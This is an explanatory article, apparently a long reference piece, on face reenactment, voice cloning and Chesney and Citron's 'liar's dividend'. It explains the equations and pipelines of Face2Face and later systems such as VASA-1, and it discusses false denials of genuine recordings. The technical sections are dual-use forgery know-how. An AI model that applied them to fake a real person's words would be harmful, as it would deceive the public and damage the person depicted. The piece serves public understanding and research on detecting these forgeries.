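# Face and voice reenactment and the liar's dividend

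## What are face reenactment, voice cloning and the liar's dividend?

Face reenactment alters a video of one person to give them another person's expressions. Their mouth and brows move as the other person's do, but their features, hair and surroundings stay the same. Voice cloning produces new speech that sounds like a particular person, either from typed text or from another speaker's voice. Both techniques make deepfakes, which are recordings of a person made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen.

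The liar's dividend is the benefit that someone caught by a genuine recording gains by falsely calling it a forgery. It arises because people know that deepfakes exist. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named it in 2018.

In 2016, researchers in Germany and California presented Face2Face, which used three-dimensional face models to transfer an actor's expressions in real time to a face in ordinary online video. The word "deepfake" came later, in November 2017, when a Reddit user published fabricated sexual material made with face-swapping software, according to *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025).

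### One speech, forged five ways

Suppose a mayor gives a speech promising to keep the city's hospital open, and a local television crew films it. A forger wants voters to believe she promised to close it.

Lip-syncing changes the video the least. The forger keeps the crew's footage, lays a new soundtrack over it, and has software redraw the mayor's mouth to fit the new words. The rest of the picture is real, including her gestures, which may not match what she now seems to say. Researchers at the University of Washington demonstrated this with footage of Barack Obama. He was a convenient subject because a neural network needs many examples to learn from, and there was plenty of video of him.

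Face reenactment gives the forger control of the mayor's manner as well as her words. An actor smirks at a camera while talking about the patients, and in the television footage the mayor smirks too. Goldstein and Lohn (2024), in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, call this technique "puppet master". Studies differ on where reenactment ends and lip-syncing begins. *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026), a study of deepfake video, counts mouth motion driven by another source as a kind of reenactment, while *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of detection software, treats lip-syncing as a class of its own. A useful distinction is whether another person's performance or a soundtrack drives the face.

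A face swap changes who appears to be there. The forger films an actor at a similar lectern announcing the closure, then puts the mayor's face on the actor, because swapping a face into the crew's footage would put a stranger's face on the mayor's body. The posture and hands are the actor's, and so is the voice unless the forger replaces it. People often confuse face swaps with reenactment. The philosopher Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, describes Face2Face as imposing a famous person's face over an actor's, which is closer to a swap. The Face2Face demonstration shows reenactment, in which an actor grimaces and George W. Bush, in his own footage and with his own face, grimaces too.

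Voice cloning needs no picture. The forger gives the software samples of the mayor's speech, types a sentence about closing the hospital, and releases the result as a leaked phone call. VoCo, an early system that researchers at Princeton and the software company Adobe presented in 2017, let a user alter a recording by typing new words into its transcript. Cloning also supplied the voice that the video techniques lacked, since a face that moves convincingly is of limited use with the wrong voice. BuzzFeed's well-known 2018 deepfake of Obama relied on the actor Jordan Peele, a gifted mimic, for the voice.

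The last possibility is to generate the whole video. The forger writes a description of the mayor addressing a private dinner, and a model produces the room, the guests, the mayor and the announcement. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, describe this as a move from "evidence tampering" to "event fabrication". This makes the clip harder to check, because it has no original, whereas a journalist may be able to find the original of an altered video or image. In 2018, for example, someone circulated a doctored image of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, tearing up the US Constitution. Fact-checkers could quickly compare it with the genuine picture, already in wide circulation, in which she tears up a shooting target.

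A misleading clip doesn't require any of these techniques. If the mayor said "I will never close this hospital", the forger can cut the word "never". The result is a cheapfake, a misleading recording made without machine learning by cutting, slowing or miscaptioning real material.

Academic definitions of "deepfake" mostly describe identity swaps, and few cover the changes of expression involved in reenactment. Liu and colleagues examined 826 peer-reviewed papers and found an explicit or implied definition in 659. Of these, 628 described transferring one person's identity to another, as a face swap does, while only 60 covered altering a person who keeps their own identity, which included changes of expression. A language model did the sorting, and the team rechecked by hand the 120 papers where its reasoning and its answer disagreed. The exact counts therefore deserve some caution, but the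 gap is too wide for that to matter much. Nearly all the definitions (624) also included an intent to deceive, which would exclude the Obama video, made as a public warning about the technology. Chesney and Citron used the term more broadly, for any hyper-realistic digital falsification of images, video or audio.

### Why a recording outranks a person's word

When we take someone's word for something, we rely on their honesty and competence, but a camera seems to need neither. Drawing on philosophers of photography, Rini compares a painting to testimony, because it depends on the painter's skill and choices, and argues that a photograph is closer to seeing the thing oneself. In 1882 the Georgia Supreme Court called the photograph a "dumb witness" and thought it more accurate than witnesses' memories. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) sets this case against a long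 record of contemporaries who knew that photographs could mislead. The essayist Oliver Wendell Holmes, father of the Supreme Court justice, joked in 1861 that a lady's portrait could come out of the finishing room looking ten years younger. Recordings gained authority because they kept settling arguments that testimony could not, even though they could be forged. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, then resigned within weeks of having to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter who turned out to have recorded him. He conceded that the voice perhaps sounded like his but said he could not tell, since he heard his own voice only through his own body. The public did not believe him, and he too resigned. Rini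 adds that the possibility of being recorded also gives people a reason to tell the truth.

### How Chesney and Citron described the dividend

The idea of the liar's dividend appeared a few months before the name. On 21 February 2018, *Deepfakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018), published on the national security law site Lawfare, gave two reasons why fakes would erode the trust that democracy needs. The obvious one was that they would bring a dangerous new kind of falsehood. The other was that the public might become "more willing to disbelieve true but uncomfortable facts", since awareness of deepfakes would supply a ready excuse. In this version the audience, not a liar, makes the excuse, because they would rather not believe what they have seen.

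Chesney and Citron describe the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*, a long law article that they posted as a draft in July 2018 and published in the *California Law Review* in 2019. Most of the harms it surveys involve people believing something false, such as blackmail with invented footage, careers ruined by a fake video, or a forged clip released on the eve of an election. The last harm on the list is the liar's dividend, which Chesney and Citron call "different in kind" because "some of the most dangerous lies take the form of denials".

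Chesney and Citron describe two ways in which deepfakes help a person deny the truth. The first is to fake counter-evidence. For example, a mayor accused of taking a bribe at a meeting might release footage of the meeting altered to show no money changing hands. Chesney and Citron consider this a high-risk strategy, though less so when the press is not involved and nobody on the other side has the technical skill to expose the fraud. The second, which they named the liar's dividend, is to claim that a genuine recording is a deepfake. This requires no software or skill.

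In their account, once the public learns that software can fake video and audio convincingly, people become readier to doubt any recording, and they have no way to doubt only the forged ones. Someone caught by an authentic recording can therefore appeal to the same doubt, because scepticism "can be invoked just as well against authentic as against adulterated content". Warning people about deepfakes is the natural defence against being fooled, but it also makes false denials more believable. In their words, the dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public".

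Chesney and Citron expected conditions to favour the tactic. Distrust of the press was already high, and President Trump and his allies had made "fake news" a routine reply to damaging reports, so "deep-fake news" seemed likely to follow. People also tend to accept what pleases them and discount what does not, so a denial need only give supporters a respectable reason to keep believing what they already did. In their view, authoritarian leaders would be among those who benefit, because once truth becomes a matter of opinion, power goes to those whose opinions are most prominent.

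All of this was a prediction by two lawyers, who offered no measurements. Its weakest part is probably the word "proportion". Goldstein and Lohn distinguish scepticism from truth discernment, the ability to tell true material from false. People who are told only that much of what they see online is fake may reject more forgeries, but they may also judge more authentic recordings to be fake. Teaching them to check a clip against reliable sources, or explaining how the liar's dividend works, should make them less likely to believe a false denial. If that is right, the paradox holds for crude warnings and much less for good teaching. Goldstein and Lohn suspected that the public rhetoric of the time was mostly crude, though they noted that few studies had tested this directly. On the narrower question of whether denial works, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle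 and Appel, 2026) has since reported an experiment in which dismissing genuine audiovisual evidence as fake looked like a workable strategy for politicians.

### Deception, general doubt and false denial

Discussions of deepfakes often run three different problems together, and the mayor can help to separate them.

In deception, a forged clip shows the mayor announcing the closure, and voters believe it. The forger is the liar, and the mayor is a victim.

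People can come to doubt recordings in general even when nobody falsely claims that a particular one is fake. For example, voters who have heard a lot about deepfakes may dismiss every clip, including an authentic one of a politician promising to keep a hospital open. The recording then doesn't help her, even though she was telling the truth. Rini considers this general doubt the technology's most important risk, more serious than people believing fakes, and suggests that as audiences grow savvier they may come to "reflexively distrust all recordings". Gazis and colleagues call it "evidentiary erosion" and list it separately from the liar's dividend.

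In a false denial, an authentic recording captures the mayor privately agreeing to sell the hospital, and she calls it a deepfake, knowing that it is real. Goldstein and Lohn point out that a campaign worker or an anonymous account can make the denial for her, with less risk to her reputation if someone later proves the recording genuine, and that the denial can be as vague as a remark that nobody knows what to trust these days.

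False denials exploit general doubt about video, but either can occur without the other. Voters who generally distrust online video might still reject the mayor's story because forty people were in the room when she agreed to the sale. Her supporters might trust video but believe her anyway because they trust her more. A survey that finds falling confidence in footage therefore does not establish that liars benefit from it, nor does a successful denial establish that the public has stopped trusting video.

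A deepfake claim, a statement that some recording is a deepfake, can be a lie, but it can also be true or an honest mistake. In September 2023 an audio clip spread in Slovakia in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a pro-Western party, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the coming election. The clip was fake, so anyone who called it a deepfake was right. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents thought that he had died and that the army was using a forged image of him to hold on to power. Rini thinks the video was probably not a deepfake, since Bongo later reappeared, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. Those who made it may well have believed it, and a sincere mistake about a genuine recording can evidently do as much damage as a lie.

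Observers usually have to respond to a deepfake claim before they know whether it is true. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a study of the International Criminal Court, therefore uses the more neutral term "synthetic doubt" for any objection that evidence may be AI-generated or AI-manipulated, whether or not the objection is well founded. Judges rarely know at the outset whether an item is fake, yet they must decide how closely to examine it. The term "liar's dividend" assumes that the claim is false, so it fits only once someone has shown that the recording is authentic, and strictly only if the person denying it knew that.

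## How does Face2Face put one person's expressions on another person's face?

Face2Face uses a target video, which is an existing clip of the person whose face it will change, such as the television footage of the mayor, and a source video, which is a live webcam feed of an actor. The program builds a three-dimensional model of each face. It reads the actor's expression from the source model nearly thirty times a second, gives the target model a matching expression, and draws the altered face back into the target clip. The mayor's head still moves as it did in the original.

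*Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a computer vision conference in 2016, uses a method called analysis by synthesis. The program draws an artificial face, compares it with a video frame, and adjusts the drawing's settings until the two match. The settings that give the best match then describe the real face. Expression has its own settings, so the program can change those and leave the rest alone.

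### Describing a face with numbers

The face model is a mesh of about 53,000 points, or vertices, which form 106,000 triangles. Two equations give its shape and colour:

M_geo(α, δ) = a_id + E_id α + E_exp δ

M_alb(β) = a_alb + E_alb β

M_geo lists the position of every vertex. It starts from an average face, a_id. The matrix E_id holds 80 ways face shapes vary, and the 80 numbers in α set how much of each to add. The 76 numbers in δ do the same for the expression variations in E_exp. M_alb lists the skin's reflectance at each vertex, which is its colour without the effects of light or shadow. It starts from an average, a_alb, and β sets how much to add of each of the 80 variations in E_alb. Together, α and β describe the person's identity. To make the mayor smirk, the program keeps her α and β and changes only δ.

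The average and the variations in shape and skin colour come from high-quality scans of 200 people. The expressions come from two existing sets, one that artists made by hand and one that researchers derived from scans. Face2Face uses the same data as an earlier system, which Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues describe in their 2015 paper *Real-time Expression Transfer for Facial Reenactment*.

A picture of a face also depends on the light, the pose of the head and the camera, so the program has to estimate those too.

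| Symbol | What it describes | Numbers | When the program estimates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | shape of the face | 80 | once per person |
| β | skin reflectance | 80 | once per person |
| δ | expression | 76 | every frame |
| γ | lighting | 27 | every frame |
| R, t | rotation and position of the head | 6 | every frame |

The 27 lighting numbers consist of nine each for red, green and blue. They describe soft light from distant sources and cannot represent a sharp shadow. These 269 numbers and a few camera settings, κ, are all the unknowns, P.

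### Fitting the model to a frame

To find P, the program minimises a score that Thies and colleagues call an energy. A lower energy means a better fit:

E(P) = w_col E_col(P) + w_lan E_lan(P) + w_reg E_reg(P)

E_col compares colours:

E_col = (1/|V|) Σ_p ‖C_S(p) − C_I(p)‖

V is the set of pixels that the synthetic face covers, |V| is the number of pixels in V, and p is one of them. C_S(p) is that pixel's colour in the synthetic image, and C_I(p) is its colour in the input frame. The double bars give the distance between the two colours. The formula doesn't square this distance, so a pixel with ten times the error counts ten times as much, rather than a hundred times. This limits how much a stray lock of hair, which the model cannot draw, distorts the fit.

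E_lan compares the positions of landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth, which a separate piece of software finds in each frame:

E_lan = (1/m) Σ_j c_j ‖f_j − Π(Φ(v_j))‖²

The software finds m landmarks in the picture. It places landmark j at position f_j with confidence c_j, and v_j is the matching vertex on the mesh. Φ moves the vertex to where the head is by computing R v_j + t, and Π projects the result onto the flat image. The term is large when, for example, the model's mouth corner lies far from the real one.

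E_reg measures how unusual the face is:

E_reg = Σ_i [(α_i/σ_id,i)² + (β_i/σ_alb,i)²] + Σ_k (δ_k/σ_exp,k)²

Here i runs over the 80 shape and reflectance numbers, k over the 76 expression numbers, and each σ is the standard deviation of the number above it. A number one standard deviation from its average adds 1 to the sum, and a number three standard deviations away adds 9.

The weights are w_col = 1, w_lan = 10 and w_reg = 0.000025. They mostly compensate for the different units of the three terms, so the tiny value of w_reg doesn't mean the regulariser, E_reg, is unimportant.

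Each term covers a weakness in the others. The colour term uses every visible pixel, so it is precise, but only when the model is already nearly in place. If the model's lips start well above the real ones, the program compares lip with skin, and a small move in the right direction may not improve the score. The landmarks pull the model into roughly the right position, where the colour term can take over. There are too few landmarks to align the face precisely on their own, as Thies and colleagues found when they tested combinations of terms on their 2015 system. With landmarks alone, the rendered face was out of line with the video by 0.73 pixels on average. Adding colour cut that to 0.12. Adding depth-camera measurements as well reduced the average error in the three-dimensional shape from 3.26 to 2.26 millimetres but did not improve the alignment, which was 0.13 pixels. This suggests that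 a forger can manage without depth data, because viewers see only the flat picture.

The regulariser, E_reg, is needed because many different faces could produce the same image. A dark patch on a cheek could be dark skin or weak light, and a large face far from the camera looks much like a small one close to it. Among explanations that fit the pixels about equally well, E_reg makes the program choose the one with the more ordinary face.

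No formula gives the minimum directly, so the program improves its guess in steps. The unsquared distances in E_col are awkward for the fastest methods, which need sums of squares. The solver gets round this by writing each distance as its square divided by itself, then filling in the divisor from the previous round:

‖r(P)‖ ≈ ‖r(P)‖² / ‖r(P_old)‖

where r is the colour difference at a pixel and P_old is the previous guess. The divisor is now a known constant, and what remains is a sum of squares. A graphics card can work out the contributions of thousands of pixels in parallel. The solver fits the face at reduced resolution first, which is quicker and makes it less likely to settle on a bad fit.

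### Separating the face from its expression

In a single frame, someone with naturally full cheeks can look like someone who is puffing them out. The program therefore estimates identity from six key frames at once, before the live session starts. It keeps α, β and the camera settings the same across all six but lets expression, pose and lighting vary. It can then attribute cheeks that are full in every frame to identity and cheeks that are full in only one to expression. Excluding the camera settings, fitting the frames separately would involve 6 × 269 = 1,614 unknowns. Fitting them jointly involves 160 shared unknowns and 109 for each frame, or 814 in total, estimated from the same image data.

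This takes about 20 seconds. In the original system, a person chose the key frames by hand. *FaceForensics* (2018), a collection of forged clips made with Face2Face, automated the choice by picking the frames where the head turns furthest left and right. The program also works out the camera settings, so it can handle footage from unknown cameras, which includes most online video.

From then on, identity stays fixed and the program estimates only the other 109 numbers in each new frame, for both the actor and the mayor. It copies the actor's expression and uses the mayor's pose and lighting to draw the new face in the right place and light.

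### Transferring the expression

The simplest way to transfer an expression is to copy the actor's 76 numbers into the mayor's model. The 2015 system did roughly this, after subtracting each person's neutral expression. Thies and colleagues conceded that the result might carry the actor's personal style, because two people's numbers can differ for the same expression.

Face2Face copies how the skin stretches. For each triangle i of the actor's mesh, the program computes a 3 × 3 matrix, G_i, that describes how the triangle has deformed between the actor's neutral face and the current one. It then looks for the target expression, δ_T, that deforms the mayor's triangles in the same way, as nearly as possible:

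E(δ_T) = Σ_i ‖G_i V_i − V̂_i‖²

V_i contains two edges of triangle i on the mayor's neutral face, and V̂_i contains the same edges when her expression is δ_T. G_i V_i therefore gives the edges she would have if her skin deformed exactly as the actor's did. Suppose a grin lengthens one edge on the actor's cheek from 2.0 to 2.2 millimetres, and the same edge on the mayor's broader cheek measures 3.0 millimetres. The program aims for 3.3 millimetres, the same 10% stretch, whereas adding the actor's 0.2 millimetres would give 3.2.

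It cannot hit every such aim. Each triangle supplies six equations, from two edges with three coordinates each, so 106,000 triangles give 636,000 equations for 76 unknowns. The best available answer is the one with the smallest total squared error. Finding it quickly depends on the face model being a plain sum. Each edge in V̂_i is a fixed part, from the mayor's face shape, plus fixed amounts multiplied by δ_T, which means that the whole problem reduces to

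E(δ_T) = ‖A δ_T − b‖²

The matrix A comes from the 76 expressions in the model and never changes. Only the vector b changes with the actor's face. The minimum is at

δ_T = (AᵀA)⁻¹ Aᵀ b

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The program does the expensive work on A once, in advance. For each new frame it has to assemble b and solve a system of 76 equations, which takes about four milliseconds. The answer is always a mixture of expressions already in the model, so neighbouring triangles cannot tear apart or buckle, and Thies and colleagues could drop the extra smoothing term that similar methods need.

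### Filling the mouth and blending the result

The mesh covers only skin, so if the mayor's lips were closed in the original frame and the actor opens his, the program needs another source for the teeth and tongue. Some earlier systems copied the actor's mouth, which gave the target someone else's teeth. The 2015 system used two artificial rows of teeth, with the same texture for everyone, and a stretched still image of an open mouth. The result stopped looking real if the mouth opened too wide.

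Face2Face searches the target's own footage for a frame in which the mouth already has almost the right shape, and warps it to fit. The teeth in the forged picture are then photographs of the mayor's teeth. To rank the candidate frames, the program adds three distances:

D = D_p + D_m + D_a

D_p measures how far the candidate frame's expression and head rotation are from the ones required. D_m compares distances between landmarks, such as the gap between the upper and lower lip. D_a compares the mouth's appearance partly with the actor's mouth and partly with the last mouth the program used, so that the picture doesn't flicker between unrelated frames. The comparison with the last mouth has a weight of exp(−D_m²), which shrinks towards zero as the lip distances diverge. Thies and colleagues added this weight so that the mouth could still change quickly when the expression did.

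Searching every frame would be slow, so the program sorts the footage beforehand into ten clusters of similar mouths. It then compares the wanted mouth with one representative of each cluster, which takes ten comparisons instead of 286 for a 286-frame clip. Next, it looks for a frame that resembles both the chosen representative and the last frame it used, and blends that frame with the last one to smooth the change.

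The borrowed mouth may come from a frame where the mayor stood in different light, so the program corrects its brightness and colour using the lighting numbers, γ, for the two frames. It draws the face with her identity, her current lighting and the new expression, then combines the original frame, the mouth and the new face, using weighted averages where the layers meet. The smirk therefore appears in the lighting of the hall where she spoke, regardless of the lighting on the actor.

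### How fast it ran

Thies and colleagues timed three sequences on a desktop computer with an Nvidia Titan X, a consumer graphics card. In one sequence, the card took 22.06 milliseconds per frame to track the faces, 3.98 to transfer the expression and 10.19 to render the result. The total was 36.23 milliseconds, or 27.6 frames a second. The other two sequences ran at 28.1 and 28.4 frames a second. The computer's main processor took about 8 milliseconds to find landmarks and retrieve the mouth, but it did this while the card was busy, so it doesn't add to the total. The system nearly matched the webcam's 30 frames a second, and its output was high-definition video at 1280 × 720 pixels.

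An actor could watch the result while performing and adjust the performance until it looked right. The webcam and its connections to the computer added a delay of about three frames, or a tenth of a second.

The three target clips in the timing test had 431, 286 and 392 frames, so the longest would last about 14 seconds at 30 frames a second. The altered videos ran for up to 1,791 frames, or about a minute.

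### How good the forgeries were

A reenactment normally can't be checked against a correct answer, because the target never made the expression. Thies and colleagues got around this by having a person drive their own video, so that each original frame shows what the output should look like. The first half of the 2,186-frame video supplied the mouth interiors. The output was out of place by 0.33 pixels on average in that half, and by 0.42 pixels in the second half, where the program had to use mouths from the first. Both errors are small, and the modest rise suggests that the mouth search also works on new speech. The test is easier than a real forgery, though, because the actor and the target have the same face and habits of expression. It also doesn't measure whether people would be fooled.

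Later studies tested whether people could spot forged frames. In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) showed 143 people, mostly computer science students, 60 still images each, for two to six seconds per image. Half the images were forged by one of three methods. Participants judged 71% correctly when the images were lightly compressed and 61% when they were heavily compressed, as images often are on social media, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants found Face2Face forgeries harder to spot than face swaps, probably because changing an expression disturbs the picture less than changing the person. In *FaceForensics*, viewers did little better than chance on compressed Face2Face images. Viewers in both studies had only seconds to decide, and because they saw stills, they could not look for odd movement.

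Face2Face can leave visible errors around hard shadows and shiny highlights because its lighting model assumes matt skin and soft light. Long hair and beards that cover part of the face also cause problems. The 76 expression numbers miss fine detail such as small wrinkles. In *Researchers present facial manipulation software* (2016), an interview published by his university, FAU, Thies said that the system could not yet transfer subtle gestures, though clear movements worked well. If the target clip is very short, or the person in it hardly moves, the system has too few mouth images to choose from and the mouth jumps visibly. Rössler and colleagues add that tracking fails on faces in profile and on heads turned more than 45 degrees, and they picked their clips by hand to avoid covered faces.

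These limits protected public figures least. A televised speech is close to ideal material because the politician faces the camera, in good light, and talks at length. Thies and colleagues reenacted clips including a speech by Obama, a television interview with Donald Trump and a New Year address by Vladimir Putin.

### What was new

Earlier systems had done parts of this. In 2014, *Automatic Face Reenactment*, by Garrido, Valgaerts and colleagues, used about ten seconds of webcam footage to put a user's face into an existing clip with no manual work. Despite the title, this was a face swap. It was also slow, taking about four seconds to track each frame. At 25 frames a second, a 22-second clip would need more than half an hour of tracking, plus several minutes to match and blend the faces. A dubbing system that Garrido and others published in 2015 changed the expressions of the person on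 screen with highly realistic results, but it ran slowly and needed the whole clip in advance.

The 2015 system by Thies and colleagues was already fast enough for live use, but it had to film each person with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point as well as its colour. A forger would therefore have needed the target to sit in front of one. Face2Face needed only ordinary colour video, which mattered more for forgery than speed did, because the target could be anyone who had ever appeared in a suitable clip, with or without their knowledge.

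### What its makers wanted it for

Thies and colleagues mention translation most often as a use for Face2Face. In a video conference, the speaker's face could move with the interpreter's words, and in a dubbed film the actor's lips could match the new language. On the *Face2Face* project page (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2016), they also list film editing and game characters, and say the project grew out of medical research on patients with a cleft lip and palate. Thies suggested in the interview that stroke patients with mild facial paralysis could use the system to practise expressions.

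The Face2Face team knew that people could misuse it. Thies acknowledged a high risk of manipulation but said that high-quality photo and video editing had long existed. The group's web page makes the same argument about Hollywood, and says that the new part was altering existing video in real time on an ordinary computer. That is a fair description of the research, but this new ability also created the risk, since film studios had the money and staff to fake footage and most forgers did not. The group planned to work on detecting forgeries, and its web page suggests that the same face tracking could help by comparing a person's expressions in a suspect clip with those in a genuine one. Nießner and Thies (2018, *EU Commission*) report that they demonstrated Face2Face live in Brussels in October 2018, at a conference on protecting the 2019 European elections from interference.

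Thies also hoped that the paper and its demonstration video would make people more aware of manipulation. Chesney and Citron argue that this awareness makes false denials easier to believe.

Face2Face changed only the video, so the original soundtrack would no longer match the lips. This was not a drawback for interpreting, because people needed to hear the interpreter's own voice. But a forger who wanted a mayor to announce the closure of a hospital still had to find a good mimic until voice cloning became cheap.

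## How did forging a face and a voice become cheap?

Someone who falsely calls a recording a deepfake needs an audience to believe that somebody could have made one. Few people could do so in 2016. Even with Face2Face, a forger needed an actor, a mimic and suitable video of the target. Researchers removed these requirements one by one over the next decade, and a forger can now start with a photograph and a few seconds of speech. Many people have put that much online, so a small-town mayor can dismiss a recording as a deepfake about as plausibly as a president can.

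Most of the saving came from replacing models of one person with broad models trained on thousands of people. Early systems learned a single person's face from many recordings of that person, which Gazis and colleagues call "closed-world" generation. In what they call "open-world" generation, a broad model has already learned how faces or voices vary, so it needs only enough images or audio of the target to determine which face or voice to produce. Training a broad model costs far more, but the developer pays for it once and every later forger benefits.

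### Seventeen hours of one speaker

Lip-syncing removed the need for an actor to perform the facial movements. In *Synthesizing Obama*, Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017) worked out Barack Obama's mouth movements from a recording of his voice, then placed the new mouth in existing video of him.

The program summarises the sound as 28 numbers for every hundredth of a second, which describe its loudness, its mix of frequencies and how both are changing. It describes the mouth by 18 points around the lips and compresses their 36 coordinates to 20 numbers. A recurrent neural network converts the sound numbers into mouth numbers. It carries a memory from one instant to the next, which it needs because the shape of a mouth depends on where the lips were a moment earlier.

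The lips also move before the sound. Obama's mouth is already open when he starts to say "America". The network therefore waits 200 milliseconds before it produces each mouth shape, so it can use the speech that follows. On speeches held out of training, its error was 5.78 with a delay of 50 milliseconds, 4.40 with 200 and 5.09 with 400.

To draw the mouth, the program finds the frames of the target video whose mouth shapes come closest to the one it wants. It turns each face to the front and takes a weighted median of the colours at every pixel. The weight of frame i is

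w_i = exp(−‖S_i − S‖² / 2σ²)

where S is the wanted mouth shape, S_i is the shape in frame i, and σ sets how fast the weight falls as the match gets worse. Using few frames gives a sharp picture that flickers, and using many gives a steady but blurred one. The blur was worst on the teeth, so the team picked out frames by hand in which Obama's teeth were clearly visible and copied the fine detail from those. The program also slows the target video in places, so that his head is still when his voice pauses, and bends the new jaw to meet the old neck.

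The team used 300 of Obama's weekly addresses, totaling 17 hours of video and 1.9 million frames. Ten machines took about two weeks to find and straighten the face in every frame. Training the network then took two to three hours on one graphics card. Forging a video for 66 seconds of speech took 45 minutes on a single processor core, or three minutes on 24 cores.

The lips matched the speech better each time the training footage was increased, from three minutes to one hour, then to seven and fourteen hours. A forger with only a few minutes of footage of a mayor would have had poor results. The system also took Obama's real voice as its input, so it could put words he had said on one occasion into video of another, but could not make him say anything new.

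### From hours of footage to one minute

*Deep Video Portraits* (Kim, Garrido and colleagues, 2018) again used an actor but needed only about a minute of footage of the target. Several people from Face2Face worked on it, and it began the same way, by fitting a three-dimensional face model to the actor and the target. The model uses 261 numbers to describe each frame. The program copies the actor's expression, head position, gaze and blinks into the target's model and draws the result, which looks like a crude computer-game face with no hair, neck or background.

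A neural network then turns the crude drawing into a realistic picture. To train it, the program draws the face as it was in each frame of the target's own video, so the correct answer is the frame itself. Training looks for the network T* that satisfies

T* = arg min_T max_D [E_adv(T, D) + 100 · E_pix(T)]

T is the network that makes the pictures, and D is a network trained to distinguish them from real frames. E_adv is high when D succeeds. Training adjusts D to raise E_adv and T to lower it, which pushes T to make pictures that are harder to distinguish from real ones. T is also trained to lower E_pix, the average difference in colour between its picture and the true frame, which keeps it from producing a realistic picture of the wrong thing. Two networks trained against each other like this form a generative adversarial network.

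Face2Face had pasted a new face into an existing frame. Kim and colleagues generated the whole frame, so their actor could also turn the target's head, and the hair, shoulders and even the shadow on the wall moved to match. When the network trained on the first two thirds of a genuine video and then reproduced the rest, its colours were off by 2.9 to 4.8 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255. The errors were larger on the upper body, where the crude drawing gives no guidance.

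The remaining obstacle was computing time. On a single graphics card, training a network took 10 hours for images of 256 × 256 pixels and 42 hours for 512 × 512. Each network worked for only one person in front of one background, so a forger had to train another to change either.

### One photograph

The next system needed no training for each target. In *First Order Motion Model for Image Animation* (2020; first presented in 2019), Siarohin, Lathuilière and colleagues animated a still photograph by copying the motion in a video of someone else. For faces, they trained the network once, on 19,522 clips of people taken from YouTube.

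In training, the network receives two frames from the same clip and must rebuild the second from the first, using only a short description of how things have moved. No one labels the eyes or mouth. The network learns to place ten keypoints, and they come to follow the parts that move because it can't rebuild the frame well otherwise. Each keypoint has a position, given by two numbers, and a 2 × 2 matrix that describes how the area around it stretches and turns, so 60 numbers describe the motion in a frame.

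To draw a pixel at position z in the new frame, the program has to know which part of the photograph to take it from. Near keypoint k, the answer is approximately

s_k + J_k (z − d_k)

Here s_k is the keypoint's position in the photograph, d_k is its position in the driving video, and J_k is a matrix that compares the local stretching in the two pictures. If the keypoint is on the lips and the actor's mouth is twice as wide as the mouth in the photograph, a pixel four places to the right of the keypoint in the new frame comes from two places to the right of it in the photograph. An earlier system by some of the same researchers moved each patch without stretching it, which amounts to leaving out J_k. In a comparison of animated faces, people preferred the newer system 68% of the time.

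Some of what the new frame must show is not in the photograph, such as the teeth behind closed lips. The network estimates which areas are missing and fills them in using what it learned from other faces. Face2Face used the target's own teeth from other frames, but a system with only one photograph has to generate them.

The program animates a photographed face by copying the actor's movement since the first frame of the driving video. This keeps the proportions of the target's face, but it works only if the actor starts in roughly the same pose as the photograph. The output was only 256 pixels square, but Siarohin and colleagues published their code, so a forger no longer needed to know how to build such a system.

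### A photograph and a soundtrack

Siarohin and colleagues' method still needed someone to perform the movements. *VASA-1* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft project, animated a face from one photograph and a speech recording. Most earlier systems that animated photographs from sound had concentrated on the lips, and the rest of the face often looked stiff. VASA-1 also generated the expression, gaze, blinks and head movements.

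In the first of the system's two stages, a set of networks learns to split a picture of a face into its appearance, the person's identity, the position of the head, and the movement of the face. To keep head position and facial movement separate, Xu and colleagues took two frames from the same video, then gave frame B the head position of frame A and gave frame A the facial movement of frame B. Both results should show A's head position and B's expression, so any difference meant that the networks had mixed the two up. The team also moved expressions between different people and used face-recognition software to check that the target still looked like the same person. Adding this check to the training raised the similarity score from 0.72 to 0.80.

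Another network generates the movements from the sound by diffusion. In training, the program adds random noise to a real sequence of movements and the network learns to recover the original, given the soundtrack. To produce something new, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in 50 steps. At each step it makes one estimate with the soundtrack and one without, and exaggerates the difference. Leaving aside the other controls, the rule is

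X = (1 + λ) · X_with − λ · X_without

where X_with and X_without are the two estimates and λ was normally 0.5. This ties the face more closely to the speech. Without it, software that measures how well lips match sound gave the forged clips a score of 7.13, and with it the score rose to 7.96. Genuine video scored only 7.19, so a high score on this test does not mean that a clip looks real. On other measures VASA-1 was still some way from real video. Its heads moved less, and a general measure of distance from genuine footage stood at 106, against 29 for one set of genuine clips compared with another. The best earlier system that Xu and colleagues tested scored 210.

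VASA-1 ran live on a desktop computer with one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. It produced 40 frames a second at 512 by 512 pixels, after a delay of 170 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues had trained it for about ten days on about 500,000 short clips of several thousand people. Users would not have had to repeat the training, but Microsoft decided not to release the system because of the risk of misuse.

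### How software copies a voice

A recording of speech contains the words, how the person says them, and their timbre, which is the sound of their particular voice. To clone a voice, software has to separate the timbre from the rest.

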